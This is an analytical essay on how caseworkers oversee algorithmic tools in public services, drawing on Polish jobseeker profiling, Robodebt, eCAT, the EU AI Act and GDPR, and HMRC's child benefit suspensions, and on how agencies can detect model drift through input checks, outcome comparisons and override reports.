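The Polish employment service introduced its profiling tool in 2014. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the tool scored the answers to 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from the jobseeker's record, and a counsellor asked the other 16 questions and ticked standard answers. The score placed the jobseeker in one of three profiles. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. About a third of jobseekers were in the third profile, and most offices had almost nothing to offer them.

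Counsellors could change the profile, but according to early ministry figures they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 jobseekers in 2014, so this amounts to one or two changes per caseload. The early changes were spread widely, since 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. In later counts, the share of changed profiles was still below 4%.

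Lack of time was one reason counsellors left profiles unchanged. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each question, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. A counsellor who wanted to change a profile also had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that all such changes were recorded. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account of the system's abolition, gives lack of time as the main reason and adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

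The ministry also told staff in its training material that they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a jobseeker's attitude and his answers. This encouraged them to see an override as a way to correct the jobseeker rather than the tool.

However, counsellors used their judgement earlier, when they entered the answers, so the low override rate does not show that they simply deferred to the tool. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work, and none of its 22 possible answers covered homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless client, one counsellor would tick "too much competition" if she thought the only problem was the lack of an address. Another looked for a related problem that was on the list, such as poor health. Some made sure that the person ended up in the third profile whatever the points came to. When counsellors adjusted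 the answers, the records showed a profile that nobody had changed, and the ministry had no report that its questionnaire was missing an answer. Jobseekers could not correct these choices, because they did not see what the counsellor ticked.

The scoring rules were even harder to dispute. The ministry refused to disclose them until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016. Officials had also adjusted the formula until the share of unemployed people in each group roughly matched their plan, which a counsellor could not have discovered from any single case.

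Staff could give their opinion of the tool as a whole. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. But AlgorithmWatch attributes the tool's abolition to pressure from outside the service. The state audit office also found the system ineffective, as well as potentially discriminatory, and the Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court. In 2018 the court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool could use, a procedural fault that had little to do with the job centres' complaints. After the ruling, the government decided to end profiling by December 2019.

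### The duty to justify an override

An agency that asks for written reasons can learn where its tool goes wrong. If 40 caseworkers write "has been promised a job", analysts know what to add to the registration form. Rambjer used such reasons to show that Swedish caseworkers could recognise some employable people.

If caseworkers must give a reason only when they override the tool, agreeing with it becomes easier. Let k be the burden of justifying an override, including the time spent typing and the worry that a supervisor will read the result. We measure k in the same units as the benefit B of helping someone in need and the loss C from a wasted place. With B = 3 and C = 1, the expected gain from overriding a flag that has a probability p of being right is (1 − p) − 3p, or 1 − 4p. A caseworker who overrides only when this gain is larger than k does so when p is below (1 − k)/4.

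| Burden of justifying (k) | She overrides flags with a chance of being right below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 7.5% |

If k is 0.4, she follows a flag that has a 20% chance of being right, although overriding it would be better. If k is 0.7, she follows even the warehouse worker's flag, which has only a 10% chance of being right.

Requiring a written reason for each override may be worthwhile if the burden is small. A caseworker who judges the probabilities well will first give up the overrides that gain the least, and the form may also stop a colleague from overriding on a whim. This argument is weak where interviews last four minutes, because ten minutes of typing would be a very large burden. We can't tell from the Polish experience how much the justification itself mattered, since counsellors were also short of time and afraid of their supervisors. A trial that required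 reasons in a random half of offices could measure its effect.

An agency could remove most of the imbalance between overriding the tool and following it by asking for a reason in a random one in ten cases, whether or not the caseworker followed the tool. Analysts would get fewer reasons for overrides but could compare them with reasons for agreement. Alternatively, the agency could ask staff to explain every override by choosing from a short list, with options such as "I know something the tool does not", "the record is wrong" and "the tool is often wrong about people like this". The software could send the second answer to whoever maintains the data and the third to the manager responsible for the tool, so that an override also started a dispute about the record or an objection to the tool. But if supervisors use the answers to assess staff, staff will probably pick the safest one.

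### eCAT and the missing argument

A caseworker can justify an override only if the software lets her make one. In the United States, examiners who make the initial decision on disability claims must use the Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). eCAT leads the examiner through a five-step legal test on a series of screens rather than estimating a risk. It turns her answers into a standard explanation, which administrative law judges and federal courts read if the claimant appeals.

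*When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes how the agency configured version 9.0 of eCAT so that examiners could no longer use Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a decision. The agency did not amend the regulation that contains the rule.

The agency said it was concerned that examiners were using the rule inadvertently, so the change may have prevented a common mistake. The rule deals with people who can still do heavy work and generally points towards refusing the claim, so blocking it could also have helped some claimants. But the block would work the same way if the agency had misread the law. An examiner who believes that the rule decides a case cannot select it, so she cannot override the tool and explain why. A judge who reads the explanation afterwards can't tell whether the examiner considered the rule and rejected it or never had the option.

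In Talbert's other, more drastic example, the American immigration enforcement agency, ICE, removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment could produce for people in detention. He cites one study's estimate that this cut releases by half. He gives no comparable figure for disability claims, so the practical effect of the eCAT change is unknown.

He argues that changes of this kind can work as binding rules, which American agencies normally have to publish for comment before adopting. He limits this to cases where staff must use the system, the design restricts reasoning that the law permits, and the output becomes part of the record that courts review. This is one author's legal opinion, and an agency could reply that it was only organising its workflow. A more modest change that would still help staff is a free-text field for reasoning that the screens do not offer, which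 the software would have to copy into the official explanation. A judge could then see the examiner's reasoning even if it had not changed the decision.

*Algorithmic Profiling in Public Employment Services* (2024), a systematic review, reports that critics of jobseeker profiling focus on how little discretion system design leaves caseworkers and how hard it is for jobseekers to reject a score.

### What became of the warnings about Robodebt

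Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to *Part A*, the Australian Public Service Commission's account of the inquiries that followed. The scheme compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with an average of their annual pay from tax data. People then had to prove that any resulting debt was wrong.

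The method can make an honest claimant appear to have concealed income. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, $26,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, her pay comes to $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits, or $13,000 altogether.

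An officer reviewing such a case can correct it by checking the payslips. But the same error could affect anyone with uneven earnings, so the proper response was to object to the method, as some staff did. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, writes that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, expressed reservations in 2014 about putting the proposal forward without testing. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people. The Canberra Times reports that her warnings went unheeded and that she retired in mid-2017, more than two years before the scheme ended.

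Other staff stopped challenging decisions. Riotact (2023), a Canberra news site, published extracts from anonymous statements to the royal commission that investigated the scheme. "I stopped questioning decisions that I knew were wrong," one person wrote, after describing the strain of speaking every day to people with debts. An agency that counted only internal complaints might have mistaken this person's silence for acceptance.

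Melissa Donnelly, national secretary of the Community and Public Sector Union, says that staff who raised concerns were silenced, ignored or punished, and that managers used the public service's code of conduct against them. She wants stronger protection for whistleblowers. A union leader has an interest in this conclusion, and anonymous statements cannot show how many staff objected or how managers treated most of them. But the statements are consistent with Macdonald's account of the commission's report, in which public servants describe feeling silenced and some leave the service.

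The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) addressed the problem in two of its 57 recommendations. It asked the benefits agency to consult frontline staff genuinely when designing and introducing new programmes, and to set up ways for staff to give feedback openly and for managers to review and respond to it. It also recommended that senior staff spend some time in frontline service. These measures would give staff more access to managers and some kind of reply, but they set no deadline for the reply and make no one responsible for suspending a scheme while managers consider a serious objection.

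If the people who answer staff objections are also promoting the scheme, a duty to reply may produce only a more polished defence of it. Objections to a tool therefore need a route to someone outside the project, such as an internal auditor or an ombudsman. Australia's anti-corruption commission, NACC (2026), examined six people whom the royal commission had referred to it and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One of them had intentionally misled officers of another department in 2015, while the proposal for a Cabinet committee was being prepared.

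### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider that develops a tool and on the deployer that uses it. A public agency is usually a deployer, and it is also a provider if it builds its own tool. Three of the Act's articles deal with the people who work with the tool.

| | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers | Measures to give staff a sufficient understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 |
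| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk tools | A design that lets people understand the tool's limits, watch for over-reliance, and disregard, override or stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk tools | Oversight by people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 |

The dates for Articles 14 and 26 reflect the Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties were previously due to apply from August 2026. A later date of 2 August 2028 applies to high-risk AI built into regulated products, which is rarely relevant to a benefits office. For high-risk tools that public authorities already use, the Act as adopted in 2024 allowed until August 2030. The European Commission had also proposed replacing the Article 4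 training duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage training. Under either wording, Article 4 covers training and gives staff no power to contest anything.

High-risk tools include those that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so Poland's points system might well have been exempt from all these duties, even though its counsellors needed them as much as any other staff.

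Article 26 comes closest to setting the conditions for a usable override, since it refers to authority and support. An agency could hardly claim to comply if its staff had four minutes per interview and feared punishment for disagreeing. The agency must also monitor the tool and suspend its use if it has reason to think the tool poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Staff can cite this duty when they object to the tool itself. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before subjecting the workers to a high-risk tool. This requirement covers a tool that ranks caseworkers' performance, but less clearly one that scores their clients.

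Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that an organisation bases solely on automated processing. The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 made it harder for a public agency to avoid this restriction by having a member of staff confirm every result. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender, which then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, nobody would have been answerable for the automated part, because SCHUFA could have denied making a decision and the lender could not have explained how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

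The court did not set a percentage for "draws strongly". An acceptance rate of 99.4%, as in Poland, would be powerful evidence of it, while the 80% in the invented North and South offices would be open to dispute. The case was about a score that one organisation sold to another. The court's concern about a gap in protection seems to apply also to a score that an agency produces for its own staff, but the court did not rule on that situation.

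Data protection authorities have tried to define meaningful human involvement in automated decisions. Under the European guidelines on Article 22, oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), apparently by the Dutch data protection authority, repeats this test but concedes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, lists several common but mistaken assumptions in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), including that a system's operators have the authority to decide and the means to override it. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should continuously assess whether human control works, because ineffective oversight could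 make matters worse for the people affected.

If regulators treat very high agreement with the tool as a warning sign, managers may be tempted to set a target for overrides, which would encourage random overrides like South's. A regulator would learn more from interview times, the inputs that staff can see, and what happened to the last person who objected.

These rules mainly give the agency duties and give staff few rights. Article 22 protects the person affected. If a caseworker lacks the time or authority that Article 26 presupposes, the agency is in breach, but the article gives her no right to demand more time. Her firmest rights under the AI Act apply only to infringements. Anyone with grounds to suspect one can complain to the supervising authority, and the EU's whistleblower directive protects staff who report one. A caseworker who thinks a lawful tool is useless, as 44% of Polish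 job centres did, has to rely on whatever procedure her employer or union has arranged.

### Does oversight make bad tools acceptable?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. He surveyed 41 documents, mostly laws and bills, that prescribe or recommend human oversight. His argument has four premises:

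1. Governments permit algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees each decision.
2. People cannot reliably do what this oversight requires of them.
3. The rules therefore leave a tool's faults in place while making the tool look safe to adopt.
4. The rules also shift blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the staff who operate it.

He concludes that legislators should stop relying on human oversight as the main safeguard.

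The survey supports the first premise well, but it covers only overrides, where a person uses their judgement when making a particular decision. Green's criticism doesn't extend to a right to have data corrected or to object to the tool. Those rights may work even where overrides fail.

To support the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, he cites studies in which people followed wrong advice, overrode correct advice and gained nothing from explanations. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Gaudeul, a researcher at the European Commission, has since found similar problems in a large experiment on discrimination. Overseers were more inclined to discriminate when the AI suggested it, and they overrode fair recommendations to follow their own discriminatory preferences.

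The evidence does not uniformly support this premise. Green mentions Allegheny's screeners as an exception, and the later child protection trial by Grimon and Mills found that teams with a score reduced injuries to children. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) offers a different reply in *How Context Matters*. She observes that research has concentrated on the limits of human thinking, and she identifies four other influences on oversight from the Polish case: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. If Polish counsellors accepted wrong profiles because they had a few minutes and feared their supervisors, their failure is weak evidence of what people could do under better conditions. Green accepts that training and better design could improve oversight, but calls the extent of the improvement an open question. He considers it promising to have staff record a preliminary decision before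 they see the tool's advice, but doubts that this would be enough, since an agency usually buys a tool because it predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to check its predictions.

The third premise is about politics as much as psychology. Green's main example is *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and that changing them raises the court's worries again.

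His criticism of that ruling is convincing, but the dilemma doesn't apply to every form of oversight. An agency can let a score change decisions and still expect staff to reject it when they have specific information that contradicts it, as the warehouse worker's caseworker did. The broader claim, that oversight rules lead governments to adopt tools they would otherwise have refused, rests on examples, and nobody seems to have compared what governments adopt with and without such rules. Poland provides evidence for and against the claim. The right to change a profile did not protect the system in court, but the ministry could describe the tool as advisory for five years while staff changed fewer than 4% of profiles.

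Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation and said the technology had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Article 26 of the AI Act partly addresses the question of blame by making the agency responsible for giving overseers competence, authority and support. Article 22 of the GDPR has also become harder to evade since the SCHUFA judgment. Green wrote before that judgment that any nominal human involvement satisfied the letter of such laws, which is no longer a safe assumption.

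Green wants agencies to write a report before adopting a tool for important decisions, explaining why the tool is appropriate and what evidence shows that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the report, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. In his view, people should decide alone when the tool is untrustworthy and the decision calls for a great deal of discretion, while a trustworthy tool could make decisions that need little discretion mostly or entirely by itself. This procedure would also delay tools that help people, such as the one Grimon and Mills tested.

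Green's procedure would strengthen the position of staff who object early. When Tenille Collins questioned an untested proposal in 2014, her superiors could go ahead without answering her. Under Green's procedure, the department would have had to test the proposal before sending any debt notices.

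## Detecting that profiles have changed

A department can test a tool properly before launch and still find it unreliable a few years later, because the test covered only the people and conditions at that time. Drift is a change in the people an agency serves, or in how their characteristics relate to outcomes, that makes its model less accurate. The scores look the same on screen after drift, so staff may keep trusting a tool that has become unreliable.

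### How a model goes out of date

The share of flags that are right can fall because the mix of people has changed, even if the tool works exactly as well as before for each group. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 70% of flags on jobseekers with long employment records are right, but only 30% of flags on people with thin files. If 80% of flags concern long records and 20% concern thin files, 62% of all flags are right. If thin files grow to 40% of flags, the share falls to 54%.

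A model can also fit an agency's population poorly from the start. McGuinness, Redmond and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Probability of Long-Term Unemployment and Recalibrating Ireland’s Statistical Profiling Model*, describe how the Dutch employment service built the first version of its profiling tool with data from one province, North Holland, and later collected data from 11 offices around the country for a second version. According to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, developers usually build such models for a different population, task or setting from the one where an agency uses them. Agencies therefore can't rely on the accuracy a vendor reports.

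The link between characteristics and outcomes can change too. Ireland's profiling model, introduced in 2009 and fitted to data from 2006, predicts whether a new claimant will leave unemployment within 12 months. McGuinness and colleagues re-estimated it using claims from autumn 2018. For women, marital status no longer mattered, but having their own transport now did. For men, the length of their last job had become more important, and willingness to move for work less important. Older people were at a greater disadvantage than before. Much of the old model still held, however. Poor literacy, an earlier spell of long-term unemployment and having children still reduced people's chances of leaving unemployment.

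Lastly, a rule or data source can change. If an agency replaces its list of occupation codes, a model fitted to the old codes may give wrong results for every new file. McGuinness and colleagues cite a 2007 review of the American profiling systems, which found that states updated their models mainly because the codes for occupations and industries had changed. Some states had never updated theirs, although a 1998 government review had called for regular updates.

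### Unemployment models in the pandemic

The best-documented test of a sudden change comes from Germany. Kunaschk and Lang (2022), in *Can Algorithms Reliably Predict Long-Term Unemployment in Times of Crisis?*, used a 2% sample of the country's employment records to predict who would stay unemployed for more than six months. These were research models, since German caseworkers did not use statistical profiling. The researchers predicted each year's outcomes with a model fitted to data from two years earlier, much as an agency would have to.

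The main measure, the AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who will stay unemployed than to a randomly chosen person who won't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The table shows results for the better model, which combines many decision trees.

| | 2018 | 2020 (to September) |
|---|---|---|
| People unemployed for more than six months | 28.7% | 40.5% |
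| AUC | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Correct classifications at the best threshold | 72.3% | 62.8% |

The share of correct classifications fell by almost ten percentage points, mostly because long-term unemployment rose. A model that flagged nobody would have classified 71.3% of people correctly in 2018 and 59.5% in 2020. The lower AUC is better evidence of a problem, because it shows that the model had become worse at distinguishing people who would become long-term unemployed from those who would not.

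People who lost their jobs in 2020 had worked more in the previous year than those who registered in 2018, so the mix of people had changed. But the AUC fell by about the same amount (0.05 to 0.06) whether people had no recent work, some work or a full year of work. Kunaschk and Lang conclude that the changed mix was probably not the main cause. The remaining explanation is that the link between people's characteristics and their outcomes changed, with a good work history helping less than usual when employers had stopped hiring.

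McGuinness and colleagues think economic cycles are unlikely to affect the new Irish model much, because it relies on characteristics such as education and health. They could not test this, since unemployment was low in both of the years they compared. The German results partly support their view, since a model that used only age, gender, education and nationality lost 0.02 of its AUC between 2018 and 2020, while the fuller model lost 0.04. The fuller model still ranked people better in both years.

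At least one employment service relied more on its profiling tool during the pandemic. Interreg Europe's *StAP (Statistically Assisted Profiling)* describes the tool as essential for sorting jobseekers in this period, because staff could hardly meet anyone in person. If the tool's accuracy fell as the German models' did, staff were relying on it more heavily while it was less reliable, and they had few interviews in which to notice the decline.

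Neither the Irish nor the German study covers the recovery. An agency that fitted a new model to people who registered in early 2020 would probably have made the opposite mistake and overestimated most people's risk once employers started hiring again.

### The monitoring loop

An agency can look for drift in a repeated series of steps:

1. Compare the people registering now with the people whose files the developers used.
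2. Compare predictions with outcomes, separately for each group.
3. Collect reports from staff and complaints from the people affected.
4. Investigate whatever stands out.
5. Recalibrate, retrain or withdraw the model, and start again.

To compare inputs, analysts often use the population stability index, which comes from credit scoring. They divide cases into groups and calculate each group's share of all cases then and now. For each group, they multiply the difference between the two shares by the natural logarithm of their ratio, then add up the results. For example, if thin files have grown from 20% to 40% of all registrations, that group adds 0.20 × ln(2), or about 0.14, to the index.

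| | Share then | Share now | Difference | Logarithm of now/then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long records | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.288 | 0.058 |
| Thin files | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 | +0.693 | 0.139 |

The index is about 0.20. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action and a value above 0.25 indicates a large shift, so 0.20 would justify a closer look. These limits are conventions and ignore the number of cases. An office that sorts 100 new cases into ten groups would get an index of about 0.09 on average from chance alone.

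A high index shows that the people have changed, but the model may predict just as well for the new mix. Predictions can also get worse while the index stays low. In Germany, the share of people who stayed unemployed for six months began to rise among those who registered in September 2019, because their six months ended during the first lockdown. Nothing in their files at registration could have revealed this.

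### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Analysts have to wait for outcomes to find out whether the link has changed. Suppose a large department store closes in the invented agency's city. Over the next few months, 400 former shop workers register and get only the ordinary service. Their scores average 0.20, so about 80 should still be unemployed after a year, but 140 (35%) are.

Chance could account for a small gap. If the true risk were 20%, the standard error of the observed share among 400 people would be √(0.20 × 0.80/400) = 0.02. The gap of 0.15 is therefore 7.5 standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce. With 40 people, the same gap would be only 2.4 standard errors. That still deserves attention, but an agency that checks dozens of small groups will find a few such gaps by chance.

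The calculation treats the 400 people as independent of each other. If they all lost their jobs at the same store and compete for the same vacancies, they are not independent, and the true uncertainty is larger than calculated. Analysts should check whether former shop workers elsewhere show the same pattern before changing the model for everyone.

The agency has to make this comparison group by group. If the model slightly overestimates the risk of the agency's other 9,600 jobseekers, so that 60 fewer of them stay unemployed than predicted, the total will match the prediction and the annual figures won't show the problem.

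The agency also learns about the change late. If 100 former shop workers register each month, analysts need four months to collect 400 of them and another 12 to see what happens to the last, so they have their answer 16 months after the store closed. An input check could show the extra shop workers within a month. Caseworkers may hear even sooner, in their first interviews, that no shop in the city is hiring. Input checks and staff reports are less conclusive than outcomes, but they can prompt an investigation a year earlier.

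Analysts can detect a change sooner by using an intermediate outcome. If half of former shop workers used to find a job within three months and only a third do now, the agency has a warning after three months. The annual figure may not change by the same amount, since people may be finding jobs later rather than not at all.

### Overrides as a signal

Staff reports are easier to use if analysts can count them. If caseworkers choose their override reasons from a short list, each choice can go into a table with the date, the office, the score and the jobseeker's occupation. Analysts can then see which reasons have become more common, and for whom. (The same method works for unflagged people to whom staff give support anyway.)

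Say the invented agency flags 500 people each quarter, and after the store closes the number of overrides rises from 100 to 150. The agency can learn little from the total alone, but a breakdown shows that overrides for former shop workers rose from 12 to 52 out of 60 flags, while those for everyone else rose only from 88 to 98 out of 440. If most of the caseworkers wrote that these people had already found work at a new shopping centre, the tool may now be overestimating their risk. If the caseworkers had instead been adding unflagged shop workers to intensive support, the tool might be underestimating their risk, as in the calibration check.

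The override rate can also rise for reasons unrelated to the model. A new manager may encourage staff to use their own judgement, or staff may lose confidence after a well-known mistake. Each cause should produce a different pattern.

| | Drift | New manager | Lost confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where overrides rise | Wherever the affected people register | In one office | In most offices |
| For whom | Mainly one kind of case | All kinds | All kinds |
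| When | As the people or the labour market change | When the manager arrives | After the mistake becomes known |
| Overridden flags, a year later | More often wrong than other flags | Depends on how well staff choose | Little more often wrong than other flags |

These explanations can overlap, since drift produces mistakes that reduce staff confidence in the tool. A steady override rate can also hide a worsening model. Polish counsellors changed so few profiles that their override rate would hardly have moved even if the model had become much worse.

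Somebody has to interpret the table, and analysts may not know that a shopping centre has opened. *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* argues that policymakers must stay involved after defining the outcome, because a profiling project needs continuous dialogue between them, the analysts and the caseworkers. A monthly meeting about the ten most common override reasons would be a simple way to maintain that dialogue.

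### Feedback from labour inspections

Labour inspectors learn much sooner than caseworkers whether a flag was right. If a tool flags a restaurant for undeclared work, the inspector who visits may find out the same day whether the waiters have contracts.

*Toolkit on Risk Assessments for more efficient inspections* (Stefanov, Mineva and Karaboev, 2019), a guide for European inspectorates, treats improving the model behind Spain's anti-fraud tool (HLF) as part of the tool's working process. In such a process, inspectors record what they find at each business, and analysts use the results to adjust how the tool selects the next businesses.

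Warning signs can lose their value when economic conditions change. One example in the guide is a business with 25 to 50% of its employees on part-time contracts. In a recession, many honest restaurants might cut their staff's hours and fall into that range, and inspectors would start finding nothing to report at the restaurants flagged. If the share of confirmed flags in the sector dropped from 40% to 15%, analysts would know within a few months that the sign was no longer useful. But the inspection results have to reach the analysts first, and inspectorates told Stefanov and colleagues that they struggled with outdated and poorly connected information systems.

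In Albania, the labour inspectorate uses a tool called MIRA, developed with support from the International Labour Organization (ILO). Huibregtse, in *AI provides innovative ways to improve compliance with labour laws*, the ILO's own account, explains that MIRA applies nine algorithms to the results of past inspections. The country's inspectors make over 12,000 visits a year and collect more than 100 variables on each. The inspectorate plans 70% of its inspections from MIRA's risk assessment and selects the other 30% for different reasons, partly to gather fresh data and keep up with the labour market. That would be about 3,600 visits a year. If undeclared work moved from building sites to delivery firms, these visits could reveal it, whereas MIRA's own list might keep sending inspectors to building sites. (Inspectors know the truth only about businesses that someone chose to visit.)

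Huibregtse calls the 30% "random" but also describes them as inspections selected for reasons other than MIRA. If they include visits prompted by tip-offs, they don't show how common violations are among all businesses, as a random draw would.

The results are hard to interpret. Huibregtse reports that MIRA predicts undeclared work 30% better than the earlier warning signs did. The inspectorate's head of risk analysis says about 68% of the informal employment cases it identifies come from planned inspections, which she considers a noticeable improvement on unplanned ones. But if these are the same inspections that make up 70% of the total, they find slightly fewer cases per visit than the rest. If 1,000 visits found 100 cases, 68 would come from 700 planned visits (9.7%) and 32 from the other 300 (10.7%). Tip-offs could explain the difference, or the two percentages may cover different inspections.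 Separate monthly success rates for MIRA's choices, tip-offs and random visits would settle the question and show whether MIRA was losing accuracy.

### The UK child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Some keep receiving it after they move abroad. To find them, HMRC arranged for the Home Office to compare claims with airline passenger data and flag claimants who seemed to have been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) is the official account of what followed.

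In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs of a current British job, and dropped 12% of the flagged claims as a result. HMRC opened enquiries into 3,656 of the remaining claims and judged 61% of them ineligible, a better result than the 50% average for its other child benefit checks.

HMRC began the full rollout in August 2025 with temporary staff. It considered the payroll check too complicated for them, so it moved the check to the end of the process, after staff had already suspended the payments. The travel data also went back five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claims that matched the travel data had stayed about the same. That share alone was too crude a check on the input data. If analysts had compared the dates of the supposed departures, they would have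 seen that some were years too old to have been included in the pilot.

By October, HMRC had suspended child benefit payments to 23,794 claimants. The travel data included flights that people had booked and then cancelled. It missed returns by ferry or train, and the journeys of people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin. Some claims were for children born after the family had supposedly emigrated. The BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* reports that one mother lost her benefit after a five-day trip to New York with her son.

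The errors came to light through the people affected. Reporters at a Northern Irish news site exposed them first, according to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted*, and a joint investigation with the Guardian then found the same problem in Britain. A committee of MPs demanded answers. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had realised around mid-October, as claimants' calls increased, that it needed to act.

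HMRC got no warning from its count of complaints, because the count covered child benefit as a whole. The suspended claimants made up only about 0.3% of families, so even if they had complained ten times as often as other families, total complaints would have risen by only about 3%. The calls were more informative because HMRC could compare them with the number of open enquiries. It handled four calls for every 100 open enquiries in the week of 15 September and 13 in the week of 29 September. HMRC had expected more calls as the rollout grew, and it had no targets for claimants' experience that might have helped it judge how many were too many. After the week of 29 September, it suspended roughly another 14,000 payments before it stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October.

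By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 59% of the suspended claimants as eligible and 38% as ineligible, with the rest still open. (The Detail's headline figure for parents wrongly targeted is slightly higher.) The National Audit Office puts the comparable ineligible share in the pilot at 54%. The fall from 54% to 38% overstates how much the flags had worsened, because HMRC had begun to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents. But when HMRC brought back a simpler version of the payroll check, it could restore 5,327 payments automatically, and the original check would probably have prevented many of those suspensions.

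HMRC restarted in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It restored the early payroll check, added ferry and train data, and gave claimants a month to reply before suspending any payments. Staff checked the quality of every case and followed up with claimants by phone. At that pace, a fault that takes ten weeks to find affects 500 people, and most of them can correct it before they lose any money.

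### Recalibrating, retraining or withdrawing

An investigation should start with the data, because a broken feed or changed definition is easy to check for and can look like any other kind of drift. If there is a fault, the agency has to repair the feed and recalculate the affected scores. If the data are sound, the right response depends on whether the model still ranks people correctly.

Recalibration is enough if the tool ranks people correctly but its risk estimates are too low or too high. The invented agency's former shop workers had an average score of 0.20 and an actual risk of 35%. These correspond to odds of 0.25 (20 to 80) and 0.54 (35 to 65), so analysts could multiply the odds of everyone in the group by about 2.15. A score of 0.10 becomes 0.19, and a score of 0.30 becomes 0.48. The order within the group stays the same, but everyone who used to score between 0.20 and 0.35 now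 passes the threshold of 0.35. Managers then have to find more places or raise the threshold.

If the order itself has become unreliable, as in Germany in 2020, analysts need to retrain the model by fitting it again to recent cases. McGuinness and colleagues call their work in Ireland recalibration, but they re-estimated the whole model. Retraining is slow when outcomes take a year to observe. The Irish researchers used claims from 2018, followed them until February 2020 and published their results in October 2022. By then even the newest claims in their data were four years old.

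Latvia's service avoids part of this delay. Its tool uses the average length of unemployment among similar clients over the previous 27 months, updated each time a new client registers. But after three months of a recession, only about a ninth of that period reflects the new conditions. A shorter period would respond faster but leave fewer cases to average. Australia has re-estimated its model whenever the government introduced a new employment programme, so it could miss changes in the labour market between programmes.

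An agency should withdraw a model if it no longer does better than a simple rule, or if its mistakes do serious harm while the investigation continues. HMRC's pause was a temporary withdrawal. A tool that suspends payments is easier to stop than one that allocates support, because an employment office that stops its tool must still share out places among jobseekers. It therefore needs a fallback, such as interviewing everyone after three months.

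### Why staff stop reporting

A caseworker who reports a fault spends time on it and gets nothing for herself, so reporting makes sense only if she thinks the agency may act. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her agency acts on half of all reports or on none. Her first report then has a 25% chance, in her view, of leading to a change. She sends three reports and hears nothing. An agency that acts on half of all reports would fail to act on three in a row one time in eight, while an agency that acts on none would always do so. She should therefore now put the probability that her agency is responsive at one in nine. That gives a fourth report a less than 6% chance of achieving anything, and she may reasonably decide to see another client instead.

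She would draw the same conclusion if the agency had acted on all three reports without telling her. Either way, the agency loses its earliest source of warnings, and its managers may take the drop in reports as a sign that the model has improved.

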